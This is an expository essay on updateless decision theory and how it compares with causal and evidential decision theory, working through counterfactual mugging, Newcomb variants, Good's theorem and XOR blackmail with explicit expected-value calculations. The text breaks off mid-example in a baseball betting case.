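# Updatelessness in decision theory, and when it leaves agents worse off than causal decision theory

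## Deciding on an action and deciding on a policy

An updateless agent ranks whole plans of action by the probabilities it held before making certain observations. It then carries out its part of the best plan, even after those observations have ruled out some of the outcomes that made the plan attractive. In most decision theory, the agent instead revises its beliefs based on what it observes and picks the best act according to the revised beliefs. The two methods can lead to different choices when another party foresees how the agent would act and sets the payoffs accordingly.

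In the standard account of rational choice, an agent has a probability for each way the world might be and a utility, a number for how much it wants each outcome. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is, and the agent should take the act with the highest expected utility. This leaves open which probabilities to use when the act bears on how the world is likely to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, overlooking that studying makes passing more likely.

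### Two ways to score an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) correct the student in different ways. An EDT agent weights each state of the world by its probability given that the agent performs the act. The rule goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965, which Brad Armendt restates in much this form:

EDT value of act a = Σ P(s | a) × U(a and s), summed over the states s.

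A CDT agent counts only what the act would bring about. In the version that David Lewis published in 1981, the agent considers hypotheses k about how the things it cares about depend causally on its acts, and it weights each hypothesis by a probability that does not vary with the act:

CDT value of act a = Σ P(k) × U(a and k), summed over the hypotheses k.

Both formulas favour studying, because studying is both a sign and a cause of passing. Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, separates the sign from the cause. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw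 one-boxing, or left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing.

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that utility is proportional to money. For an EDT agent the act is strong evidence about the contents of the box:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The EDT agent one-boxes. At these stakes, it would do so with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change whether the opaque box contains the million. If q is its probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of q.

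Philosophers have disagreed about the case for over fifty years, as Wolfgang Schwarz notes in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw inside. On their view, the one-boxers' wealth shows only that the predictor gave them better options, much as the wealth of business-class passengers doesn't show that flying business class makes people rich.

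According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some causal decision theorists concede that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition will cause the prediction. They still hold that one-boxing is irrational at the time of choice. Their advice before the prediction therefore conflicts with their advice when the person chooses. Stating this conflict exactly requires an account of what happens to the agent's beliefs between those two times.

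### Observations, policies and ex ante value

An agent that observes something conditions on it. It replaces its old probability for each state, P(s), with P(s | o) = P(s and o) / P(o), where o is the observation. States that contradict the observation fall to zero and the others scale up until they sum to one. CDT and EDT agents both do this before they score their acts. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two rules side by side:

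EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | a, o].

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(a), o].

Here E is expected value, and do(a) is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting the act from outside, which removes the influence of whatever would normally have caused it. Both rules include the observation o, so an agent that follows either one is an updating agent.

Vladimir Nesov's March 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging*, on the online forum LessWrong, shows how the difference between deciding on an action and deciding on a policy can cost an agent money. A perfectly honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

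Nesov set up the problem to exclude the easy reasons for paying. The agent will never meet the predictor again, so it cannot be investing in a reputation. It had no warning, so it could not have signed a contract that fined it for refusing. Nesov also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in practically all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so the agent cannot justify paying by pointing to versions of itself that saw heads.

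An agent that has conditioned on tails assigns heads a probability of zero. For a CDT agent, paying only causes a loss of $100. For an EDT agent, paying might have been good news about what the predictor does on heads, but the agent already knows that the coin landed tails. Both agents therefore compare −$100 with $0 and refuse to pay.

The comparison comes out differently for policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. A branch is one of the ways things might have gone according to the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before the observations in question. The ex ante value of a policy is the sum, over all branches, of the branch's prior probability times the utility the agent gets there:

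V(π) = Σ P(b) × U(π, b), summed over the branches b.

For counterfactual mugging, with a prior that gives each side of the coin one half, the values are:

V(pay on tails) = 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = +$4,950.

V(refuse on tails) = 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.

The whole effect comes from the term U(π, b), because the predictor makes the agent's utility in the heads branch depend on what its policy prescribes for tails, an act the agent does not perform in the heads branch. If utility in each branch depended only on the agent's act in that branch, the agent could find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately. The updateless agent follows the policy with the highest V and so hands over the $100, while the updating agent keeps its money and has a policy with an ex ante value of zero. The updateless agent still uses evidence, since its policy can assign different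 acts to different observations. Whether an agent that knows the coin landed tails has any reason to care about the ex ante gain of $4,950 is actively disputed.

The result holds even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right with probability r whichever policy the agent follows, paying is worth $5,000 × r − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − r), so paying has the higher ex ante value whenever r exceeds 50.5%. Which policy has the higher ex ante value also depends on the prior. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a rival being that gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused the original predictor. If an agent expects to meet one being or the other, and gives the rival a probability of p, the paying policy is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the refusing policy is worth $10,000 × p. The agent should then plan to refuse if p is above about 33%.

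### Dependence and information

An agent's designer can make two choices separately. The first is whether the agent's calculation counts everything that an act is evidence for, only what the act causes, or what follows from it logically. The second is whether the calculation uses the agent's beliefs from before or after its observations. CDT and EDT differ on the first choice, whereas updatelessness concerns the second, so it is not a third theory alongside them.

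MacDermott and colleagues use a diagram to distinguish deciding on an action from deciding on a policy. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. A mechanised graph adds a second node for the mechanism behind each variable. For the agent's act, this mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which amounts to its policy when the problem has only one decision. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision rule to both the act and the mechanism of the prediction. Intervening on the decision rule therefore changes both the act and the prediction, while intervening on the act leaves the prediction unchanged.

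The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how agents treat the dependence between their choice and another's, in a case where updating plays no role. Two identical deterministic programs must each cooperate or defect without communicating. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives each program 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. A CDT agent that gives its twin a probability p of cooperating values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, so it defects. An EDT agent takes its own act as evidence of its twin's, so it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. An agent that reasons by logical dependence also cooperates, because both programs compute the same function on the same input and so must give the same output. Neither program observes anything relevant before it acts, so being updateless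 makes no difference. An updateless CDT agent still defects, because its policy does not physically influence its twin's.

A variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes isolates the effect of information. The predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing it. An updating agent that sees the million knows what both boxes hold, so it takes both, whether it follows evidential decision theory (EDT) or causal decision theory (CDT). The policy of taking both boxes has an ex ante value of $11,000 under a prior on which the predictor is right 99% of the time, because the million is nearly always missing. The policy of one-boxing when the million is there, and taking the thousand when it is not, is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues observe that both CDT and EDT agents would commit to that policy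 in advance if they could.

Three kinds of dependence and two states of information make six theories, and MacDermott and colleagues work out what each does in the three problems:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating EDT (plain "EDT") | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updating CDT (plain "CDT") | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updating, logical dependence | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
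| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Updateless, logical dependence (functional decision theory) | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

Making an updating theory updateless takes two changes. The agent must evaluate policies instead of acts, and it must stop conditioning on what it has seen. The first change is not enough on its own. Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging sees tails, conditions on tails, and only then compares policies. It values each policy π at 1 × U(π, tails) + 0 × U(π, heads), which is −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so it refuses, just as it would if it compared acts. MacDermott and colleagues find it hard even to construct a reasonable problem in which conditioning on the observation while choosing a policy differs from conditioning on it while choosing an act. They therefore prefer the name "updatelessness"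 to "policy selection".

A causal agent also gains nothing by setting aside its knowledge of the coin if it still intervenes on the act alone. Paying would leave the prediction unchanged, so it would add an expected cost of $50 and no benefit.

The kind of dependence an agent originally considered, causal or evidential, still matters after it becomes updateless. The post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (updateless decision theory) considers CDT and EDT agents that rewrote themselves to be updateless. If the predictor in counterfactual mugging made its forecast before the rewriting, the former CDT agent refuses to pay, because its rewriting cannot have caused the earlier forecast, while the former EDT agent can still pay, because its rewriting is evidence of what the predictor forecast.

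### Where the idea came from

Philosophers had defended acting on an earlier plan well before anyone spoke of updatelessness. In his 1990 book on dynamic choice, Edward McClennen described the resolute chooser, who settles on a plan and carries it out even when a fresh calculation would later favour dropping it. David Gauthier made related arguments in the 1990s about when it is rational to honour an assurance or carry out a threat. In 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed cohesive decision theory, on which an agent should follow the strategy that is best overall according to its initial probabilities.

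A separate line of work began on LessWrong, where Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009, five months after Nesov's puzzle. The name "updateless decision theory" came later, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives a string of memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. The algorithm treats the world as a program, or a range of possible programs, that contain it as a subroutine, and it works out how those programs would run for each output it could return. In counterfactual mugging, the algorithm occurs in the branch where the predictor asks for money, and the predictor's forecast of it occurs in the other branch. Because the algorithm never sets the second branch's probability to zero, it counts the $10,000 in that branch and pays.

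Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time, which could leave an agent with less than it could have had. Suppose a coin toss decides what an agent sees. The agent may ask for $10 or $20, but it gets nothing unless its answer matches the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. If the agent on heads expects that it would ask for $10 on tails, its best answer is $10, and the same holds in reverse, so it can end up with $10 instead of $20. Dai fixed this in 2010 by having the algorithm choose its whole policy at once. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes the revised procedure. Before looking at any input, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the mapping with the highest value. When an input arrives, it returns the output that the mapping assigns to that input.

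Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented functional decision theory in 2017. It combines updatelessness with logical dependence. The agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results, given that every copy and accurate forecast of the function will share that output. As Schwarz recounts in *On Functional Decision Theory*, they argue for the theory by judging a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, and agents who one-box with transparent boxes do better than agents who two-box.

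The logical part of the combination is the less secure one. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn from observation what would follow if its own function had a different output. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. In a comment on *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Dai similarly said he had declined to co-author the functional decision theory paper because it relied on logical counterfactuals, when evidential conditional probabilities might be enough.

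## How being more updateless differs from failing to take available value

One agent is more updateless than another if it ranks policies by beliefs that include fewer observations. Suppose several agents share a prior and all learn three facts, p, q and r. A fully updating agent ranks its options by beliefs that include all three facts, and a fully updateless agent ranks them by the prior, which includes none. An agent whose beliefs for ranking include only p is partially updateless, and it is more updateless than one whose beliefs include both p and q. If one agent includes only p and another includes only q, neither is more updateless, because each leaves out a fact that the other includes.

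All of these agents know p, q and r, and their policies can prescribe different acts for different observations. They differ only in the beliefs they use to rank the policies. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong reference page that Abram Demski last edited in May 2026, makes the same distinction.

A fully updateless agent can still act differently depending on what it sees, though the name might suggest otherwise. An agent that did the same thing whatever it saw could lose a great deal of expected value, as calculated from its own prior.

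### Following the light

Someone has hidden $100 in one of two boxes, with an equal chance of either. A light comes on above one box, and 90% of the time it is the box with the money. The agent may open one box. Nobody has tried to predict its choice. It has four policies, with these values by the prior:

V(open the lit box) = 0.9 × $100 = $90.

V(always open the left box) = 0.5 × $100 = $50.

V(always open the right box) = 0.5 × $100 = $50.

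V(open the unlit box) = 0.1 × $100 = $10.

Suppose the left light comes on. A CDT agent conditions on this and gives the left box a 90% chance of holding the money. It opens the left box because the expected payoff is $90, compared with $10 for the right. An EDT agent does the same, because its choice gives it no evidence about the money beyond what the light already provides. The fully updateless agent never conditions on the light, but it also opens the left box, because opening whichever box is lit is the best policy according to its prior.

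The agents agree because the utility in each branch depends only on the act in that branch. In the updateless agent's sum, the branches with the left light on contribute 0.45 × $100 = $45 if the agent opens the left box in them and 0.05 × $100 = $5 if it opens the right one. The CDT agent's figures of $90 and $10 are these amounts divided by 0.5, the probability of the left light, and dividing both by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger.

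An agent that always opens the left box has a policy worth $50 by the prior, $40 less than the CDT agent's. It has failed to take that $40 of available expected value, and ignoring an observation doesn't make it more updateless than the CDT agent. A more updateless agent would have ranked the four policies by the prior, which puts "open the lit box" above "always left".

### Why the choice of using an observation can't lower the best ex ante value

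The same point holds for any number of acts and observations. The policies that ignore the observation are the constant ones, which assign the same act to every observation. They are a subset of all policies, and the largest value in a set is at least as large as the largest value in any subset. So the best policy that may use the observation is at least as good as the best policy that ignores it.

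Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* defends this principle under the name Conditionality: a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can do so for free. Their example is a bettor who can program a computer to bet on heads or tails according to whether it rains tomorrow. She can choose heads either way, tails either way, heads only if it rains, or tails only if it rains. She never has to learn about the weather herself. Because she can still choose the same bet for both kinds of weather, she can't do worse by her present preferences than if she had to name a bet outright.

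Ahmed and Salow's proof requires only that the agent's preferences put the options in a consistent order, so the agent need not maximise expected utility. The proof holds regardless of how the values of the policies arise, so it also covers problems in which a predictor rewards or punishes whole policies.

Good's theorem, a better-known relative, concerns an agent that looks first, updates on what it sees and then chooses. L. J. Savage in 1954 and I. J. Good in 1967 each showed that free information never has negative expected utility for an agent that conditions on what it learns, as Graves (1989) recounts in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931. Graves extended the theorem to agents that learn something without becoming certain of it.

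Good's proof compares two sums. In both, U(a, s) is the utility of act a in state s.

To calculate the expected value of looking before choosing, we find, for each observation o, the act a with the largest Σ P(s and o) × U(a, s), summed over the states s. We then add up these largest values across all observations.

Choosing blind: for each act, add up Σ P(s and o) × U(a, s) over all the observations. Then take the largest total.

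The first figure can't be smaller than the second, because it uses the best act for each observation. With the light, looking first gives $45 + $45 = $90 and choosing blind gives $45 + $5 = $50. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income. If it can pick the best tax regime for each state separately, it will do at least as well as with any single regime for the whole country.

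Conditionality can hold while Good's theorem fails if an agent would choose differently before and after it learns something. Conditionality concerns policies chosen beforehand, so deriving Good's theorem from it requires a further premise, which Ahmed and Salow call Equivalence. Equivalence says that a rational agent who learns the answer and then chooses will get the same outcome as the best policy would have given it. It fails for CDT and EDT agents in counterfactual mugging, because paying is the best policy beforehand but both agents refuse once they know that the coin landed tails.

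### When looking first does harm

In Good's proof, utility depends only on the act and the state. This excludes cases where a third party reacts to the agent's being informed, or to what the agent would do with the information. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case with such a third party, a reliable predictor. An agent may take a black box or a white box, and it may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she foresaw that it wouldn't look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one.

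Suppose a CDT agent gives each forecast a 50% chance. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, which has an expected payoff of $1, compared with $0.50 for the black box. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw that it would look, so it takes the black box, which is worth $0.50 by its earlier beliefs. It should therefore not look out the window, even though looking is free and the weather is irrelevant to both boxes.

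Information can make an agent worse off even without a predictor. Schwarz also describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after learning who the villain is, because the knowledge itself changes the payoff. Good's theorem therefore requires that being informed affect what the agent cares about only through the act it then chooses.

Good also assumed that the possible observations exclude one another, so that the agent always learns the exact answer to some question. Ahmed and Salow question this assumption with a clock that has one hand, no markings and sixty possible positions. An observer can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If it points at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so the observer becomes 67% confident that the position is even, when it is odd. Likewise, when the position is even, the observer becomes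 67% confident that it is odd. Suppose the observer can buy either of two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it wins. Before looking, the observer gives each bet a 50% chance of winning and buys neither. After looking, it buys the losing bet every time. It can't correct for this, because it would have to know exactly what its evidence was, which would tell it where the hand pointed.

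Philosophers dispute whether evidence can work like this, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that it isn't obviously impossible. If it can, an updating agent may lose by looking at the evidence even when nobody predicts anything. On these assumptions, looking and updating has an expected loss of 60 cents by the agent's own prior, while never betting has an expected value of zero.

### Uncollected value

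The uncollected value of a policy is the ex ante value of the best available policy minus the ex ante value of the policy that the agent follows:

Uncollected value of π = (largest V of any available policy) − V(π).

The agent that always opens the left box leaves $90 − $50 = $40 uncollected. A CDT agent leaves nothing uncollected in the box problem, but in counterfactual mugging with a fair coin and a perfect predictor, its policy of refusing to pay leaves $4,950 − $0 = $4,950 uncollected. The fully updateless agent leaves nothing uncollected in either problem, judged by its own prior. This is true by definition, since it always follows the policy that its prior ranks highest, so it isn't independent evidence that being updateless is rational.

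The measure also depends on which policies are available. An agent that can't see the light has only the two constant policies, each worth $50, so it collects all the value available to it by following either one.

Ex ante value is only one standard for comparing agents. Another is expected value after the observation, calculated using the agent's probabilities conditional on what it has seen. A third is the realised result, the amount the agent ends up with.

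| Policy | Ex ante value | Expected value after the observation | Realised result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the left box | $50 | $90 if the left light is on, $10 if the right | $100 or $0 |
| Open the lit box | $90 | $90 | $100 or $0 |
| Refuse to pay on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay on tails | $4,950 | −$100 on tails, $10,000 on heads | −$100 on tails, $10,000 on heads |

A bad policy can get the better result in a particular case. If one agent always opens the left box and another follows the light, the first does better when the money is on the left but the right light comes on, which happens 5% of the time. It does worse when the money and the light are both on the right, which happens 45% of the time. Otherwise they tie. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about Good's theorem, on which looking is better in expectation even though a tip can still mislead.

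In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, the CDT agent is $100 ahead of the updateless agent, both in expectation and in the realised result, but $4,950 behind by ex ante value. If the predictor repeated the game many times with a fair coin, the average realised results would approach the ex ante values and the updateless agent would end up richer. Nesov's version rules out further games, so an updateless agent that has seen tails can't expect later games to make up its loss.

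### Four sources of a shortfall

When an agent ends up with less than a causal decision theorist would have, or less than it could have had, there are four possible explanations. It may have given up value in this branch for gains in others, left information unused, started from a wrong prior, or left branches out of its evaluation. Three calculations, done in order, distinguish these explanations.

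We first calculate the agent's uncollected value by its own prior. If it is above zero, the agent has either left information unused or left out branches. We can tell which by conditioning the prior on everything the agent has seen and checking whether its act was the best by the resulting beliefs. The agent that always opens the left box fails this check when the right light is on, because it takes a box worth $10 and passes up one worth $90. It has left information unused, and gains in other branches can't justify its choice, because nothing it does under one light affects its payoff under the other.

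The CDT agent in counterfactual mugging passes this check, because refusing is the best act given that the coin landed tails. Its shortfall of $4,950 appears only when the calculation includes the heads branch, so the shortfall comes from leaving that branch out of the evaluation. Partially updateless agents can have the same problem, since they rank policies using beliefs that have already ruled out some branches.

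If the agent collects all the value available by its own prior, the next step is to recompute the values with a better prior. Suppose an electrician has wired the light backwards, so that it marks the correct box only 10% of the time, while the agent's prior is 90%. Opening the lit box is worth $90 by the agent's prior but $10 by the true odds, which leaves $80 uncollected by the true odds. The bad prior causes this loss, and being updateless adds nothing to it, because a CDT agent with the same prior would make the same mistake.

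A wrong prior can hurt an updateless agent but not a CDT agent when the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging has tails on both sides, but the agent's prior is that it is fair. The updateless agent pays $100 for a gain it could never have received. The CDT agent refuses once it sees tails, whatever it had believed about the coin. The prior may also omit a possibility. The 2023 post *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents that have failed to conceive of some relevant hypothesis and proposes that they revise their priors when they become aware of it.

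Finally, an agent may take all the value available, judged by its own prior or a better one, and still lose money. In counterfactual mugging, the updateless agent pays $100 when a fair coin lands tails because being disposed to pay on tails gains it $10,000 on heads. If the predictor instead gave it the $10,000 on heads regardless of what it would do on tails, paying would add nothing on heads, and its ex ante value would be $50 below that of refusing. An updateless agent would then refuse, and an agent that still paid would be wasting its money.

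### Whether updateless agents avoid information

In 2024 Yudkowsky and Martín Soto discussed on LessWrong whether an updateless agent has reason to avoid learning things. Soto had argued that agents face a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the benefits of coordinating with versions of themselves in other branches. His example was a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. An agent that expects to play this game, and that would refuse to pay once it knew the digit, has a reason not to compute it, but also has many other reasons to learn mathematics. In describing a possible conflict between such agents, Soto called an updateless agent afraid to learn anything beyond its prior.

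Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise this as updatelessness. On his account, an updateless agent learns new information and responds as its past self would have wanted. It never needs to stay ignorant, because information doesn't break its coordination with its counterparts in other branches. He allowed one exception, for an agent that someone punishes specifically for having learned something, and he thought the punisher would have to lose something by doing so.

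Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn and conceded that he may have caricatured them for illustration. He said his objection was about whether an agent should let its later actions depend on a piece of information. More dependence lets the agent respond well to what it learns, but can also let others exploit it. Because agents with different priors will make this tradeoff differently, Soto saw no general rule for making it well and expected some agents to fail to coordinate.

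Two of Schwarz's cases show how far Yudkowsky's claim holds. In one, the window case, the predictor penalises looking. An agent that looks can get at most $1 from a reliable predictor, while an agent that doesn't look can get $2, so even an updateless agent should not look. This is Yudkowsky's exception, but the case doesn't support his view that the punisher must lose by punishing, since the predictor puts up $1 less for agents that look.

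The other case is a standard Newcomb problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account. An EDT agent should decline to look. If it looked, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so the predictor would have left the opaque box empty. An updateless agent whose policy is to look and then take only the opaque box, whatever it sees, loses nothing by looking, because the predictor responds only to which boxes it takes. Updatelessness protects the agent from information that would harm an updating agent, much as Yudkowsky said.

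The same is true of the digit of pi if the agent can plan for it. Soto noted that if the digit were useful only for answering a quiz question, the agent could resolve to work it out for the quiz and disregard it everywhere else. He thought that real agents usually can't do this, because they don't know in advance which situations they will face or how a given fact will matter in them. His remaining objection is therefore about the quality of the prior. An updateless agent doesn't avoid information, but it may have decided too early, and badly, how to respond to it.

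### Whether choosing a policy always does better

Soares and Fallenstein make the strong claim that an agent that chooses policies outperforms one that conditions on its observation whenever the two would act differently. They rely on the inclusion argument, which is that an agent selecting a policy can always select the one a conditioning agent would follow, but a conditioning agent can't always act as the best policy requires.

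Their leading example is a blackmail case. A researcher who can predict an agent from its source code has built a computer virus that would cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent would then pay him $100 million to deactivate it. A CDT agent that finds the virus already released compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays, so the researcher releases it. If the researcher predicts perfectly, an agent with a policy of refusing never faces the virus. If he misjudges such an agent with probability e and the damage is $150 million, its average loss is $150 million × e, so refusing has the higher ex ante value as long as e is below two thirds.

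Judged by ex ante value, the claim is nearly right, but "outperform" is slightly too strong because the two methods can recommend different acts and tie. If the prize in counterfactual mugging were $100 instead of $10,000, paying and refusing would both have an expected value of $0 under a fair-coin prior. With that correction, the inclusion argument is sound for two agents that share a prior and agree on what depends on their policies.

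The claim fails by the other two standards. In counterfactual mugging, when the coin lands tails, the agent that chose the better policy is $100 poorer. An argument as short as the inclusion argument favours the conditioning agent. That agent picks the act with the highest expected value after the observation, so no other act can beat it by that standard. Each method does best by the standard it maximises, so the inclusion argument can't show which standard an agent ought to use.

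Soares and Fallenstein recognise that choosing policies is not enough alone. In a variant they call retro blackmail, the researcher forecasts the agent's behaviour from its original source code, which he obtained before the agent could rewrite itself. A CDT agent that chooses policies still pays $100 million, because nothing it decides now can cause a forecast based on its earlier code, so paying is the best policy by causal standards. An agent that reasons by logical dependence treats the forecast as following from its own decision, so it refuses to pay and the researcher leaves it alone.

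They also describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, that the inclusion argument doesn't cover. A human and an updateless agent that can fully simulate him each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts it to foresee this. It does, and writes 1. If he would have written 5 against an opponent that couldn't simulate him, the agent's predictive power has cost it $4.

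The inclusion proof assumes that a policy has the same value whoever follows it. That assumption fails in Slepnev's game, because the human chooses his number based on how well he thinks the agent can predict him. A less capable agent could therefore write 5 and collect $5, while the better predictor can collect only $1.

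## Evidential agents that lose by updating in blackmail and foreknowledge cases

EDT and CDT agents both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and lose the same ex ante value. In some other problems, updating harms only the EDT agent, which then does worse than the CDT agent. Critics have used these problems to argue that EDT is irrational. In most of them, an EDT agent that ranks policies by its prior avoids the loss, so the loss there comes from combining EDT with updating.

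### The termite letter

The best known of these problems is XOR blackmail, named after "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares discuss it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). Isaacs and Levinstein trace it to earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024).

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would mean $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and reliable predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and whether she would pay him $1,000 if he demanded it by letter. He sends the letter if and only if either the house has termites or she would pay, but not both. The letter explains this rule. Paying has no effect on any termites.

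Suppose that the letter arrives and that the predictor never makes mistakes. An EDT agent works out what each response would be evidence for:

If she pays, one of the two conditions is true, so the other must be false. The house is sound and she loses $1,000.

If she refuses, the other condition must be the true one. The house has termites and she loses $1,000,000.

She therefore pays. A CDT agent reasons that the house either already has termites or doesn't, and that paying can't change this. If q is her probability that the house has termites, paying is worth −$1,000,000 × q − $1,000 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000 × q. Refusing is $1,000 better for every value of q.

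To compare the two agents by ex ante value, we need a prior. Let the chance of termites be 1%, whatever the homeowner's policy.

| Policy | Sound house (99%) | Termites (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter arrives, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, loses nothing | Letter arrives, loses $1,000,000 |

V(pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.

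V(refuse) = 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,000.

By this prior, the EDT agent does $990 worse than the CDT agent. An updateless EDT agent compares the same two figures and refuses. The predictor makes an average of $990 from each updating EDT agent he picks out and nothing from the others, without ever having to damage anything or threaten to. In the computer virus blackmail case, by contrast, the CDT agent became a target because it was willing to pay.

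Suppose instead that the predictor is imperfect and forecasts the homeowner's response correctly 99% of the time, whether or not there are termites. Among homeowners who receive the letter, a payer then has about a 0.01% chance of termites and a refuser has a 50% chance, so the EDT agent still pays. At these stakes, she pays whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 51.3%. But refusing has the higher ex ante value at every level of accuracy, because the damage is equally likely under both policies and only the payer ever hands over money.

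### What conditioning on the letter does

Before any letter arrives, the homeowner's policy is no evidence about termites, since payers and refusers have the same 1% chance of having them. But whether the letter arrives depends on both the termites and the policy. If the predictor is perfect, every payer who receives the letter has a sound house and every refuser who receives it has termites, because the predictor sends the letter only in those two cases. Statisticians call such a variable a collider. Two unrelated things influence it, and they become correlated once we look only at cases where it takes a particular value.

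An EDT agent treats that correlation as a reason to pay. After conditioning on the letter, she compares a payer whose house is sound with a refuser whose house has termites. This comparison leaves out the cases where no letter arrives, in which the payer has termites and the refuser does not. When all cases are counted, payers and refusers are equally likely to have termites, and the only difference is that a payer hands over $1,000 in 99% of cases.

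Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, gives a general account of how EDT agents come to disagree with their own earlier judgments. He proposes a principle called Weak Desire Reflection. It requires that the value an agent now puts on an act equal the value it expects to put on the act later, if all that happens in between is that it conditions on evidence. EDT agents can violate this. The value an EDT agent now gives an act a depends on its probability for each outcome x given a, which it can split up by the observation o:

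Now: P(x | a) = Σ P(o | a) × P(x | a, o), summed over the observations o.

Expected later: Σ P(o) × P(x | a, o), summed over the observations o.

The two sums can differ when the act is evidence about which observation the agent will make. In XOR blackmail, a disposition to pay is strong evidence that the letter will come, since payers receive it 99% of the time and refusers 1% of the time. Arntzenius shows that CDT agents satisfy the principle if they describe the possible causal situations finely enough, because they weight those situations by probabilities that don't vary with the act.

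He defends the principle by comparing your better-informed future self to a friend who shares your goals and prior beliefs but has learned something they can't tell you. You should follow the friend's advice, and you should trust your future self in the same way. This comparison doesn't clearly favour the homeowner's judgment after she reads the letter, because the letter doesn't correct any mistake in her earlier reasoning. She knew beforehand exactly what she would conclude from it, and she still ranked refusing above paying.

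Abram Demski had long regarded XOR blackmail as the main effective argument for CDT over EDT. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), he concludes that it gives no reason to prefer CDT, because updateless EDT also solves it and there are independent reasons to want an updateless agent. He suspects that every known example that seems to require causal reasoning may have a similar solution, though he goes on to construct a possible exception.

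### Betting on the Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius's own example of an EDT agent that loses money involves a series of baseball games between the New York Yankees and the Boston Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game a bettor called Mary must choose one of two bets. Backing the Yankees wins her $1 if they win and costs her $2 if they lose. Backing the Red Sox wins her $2 if they win and costs her $1 if they lose. With nothing else to go on, the expected payoffs are:

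Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = +$0.70.

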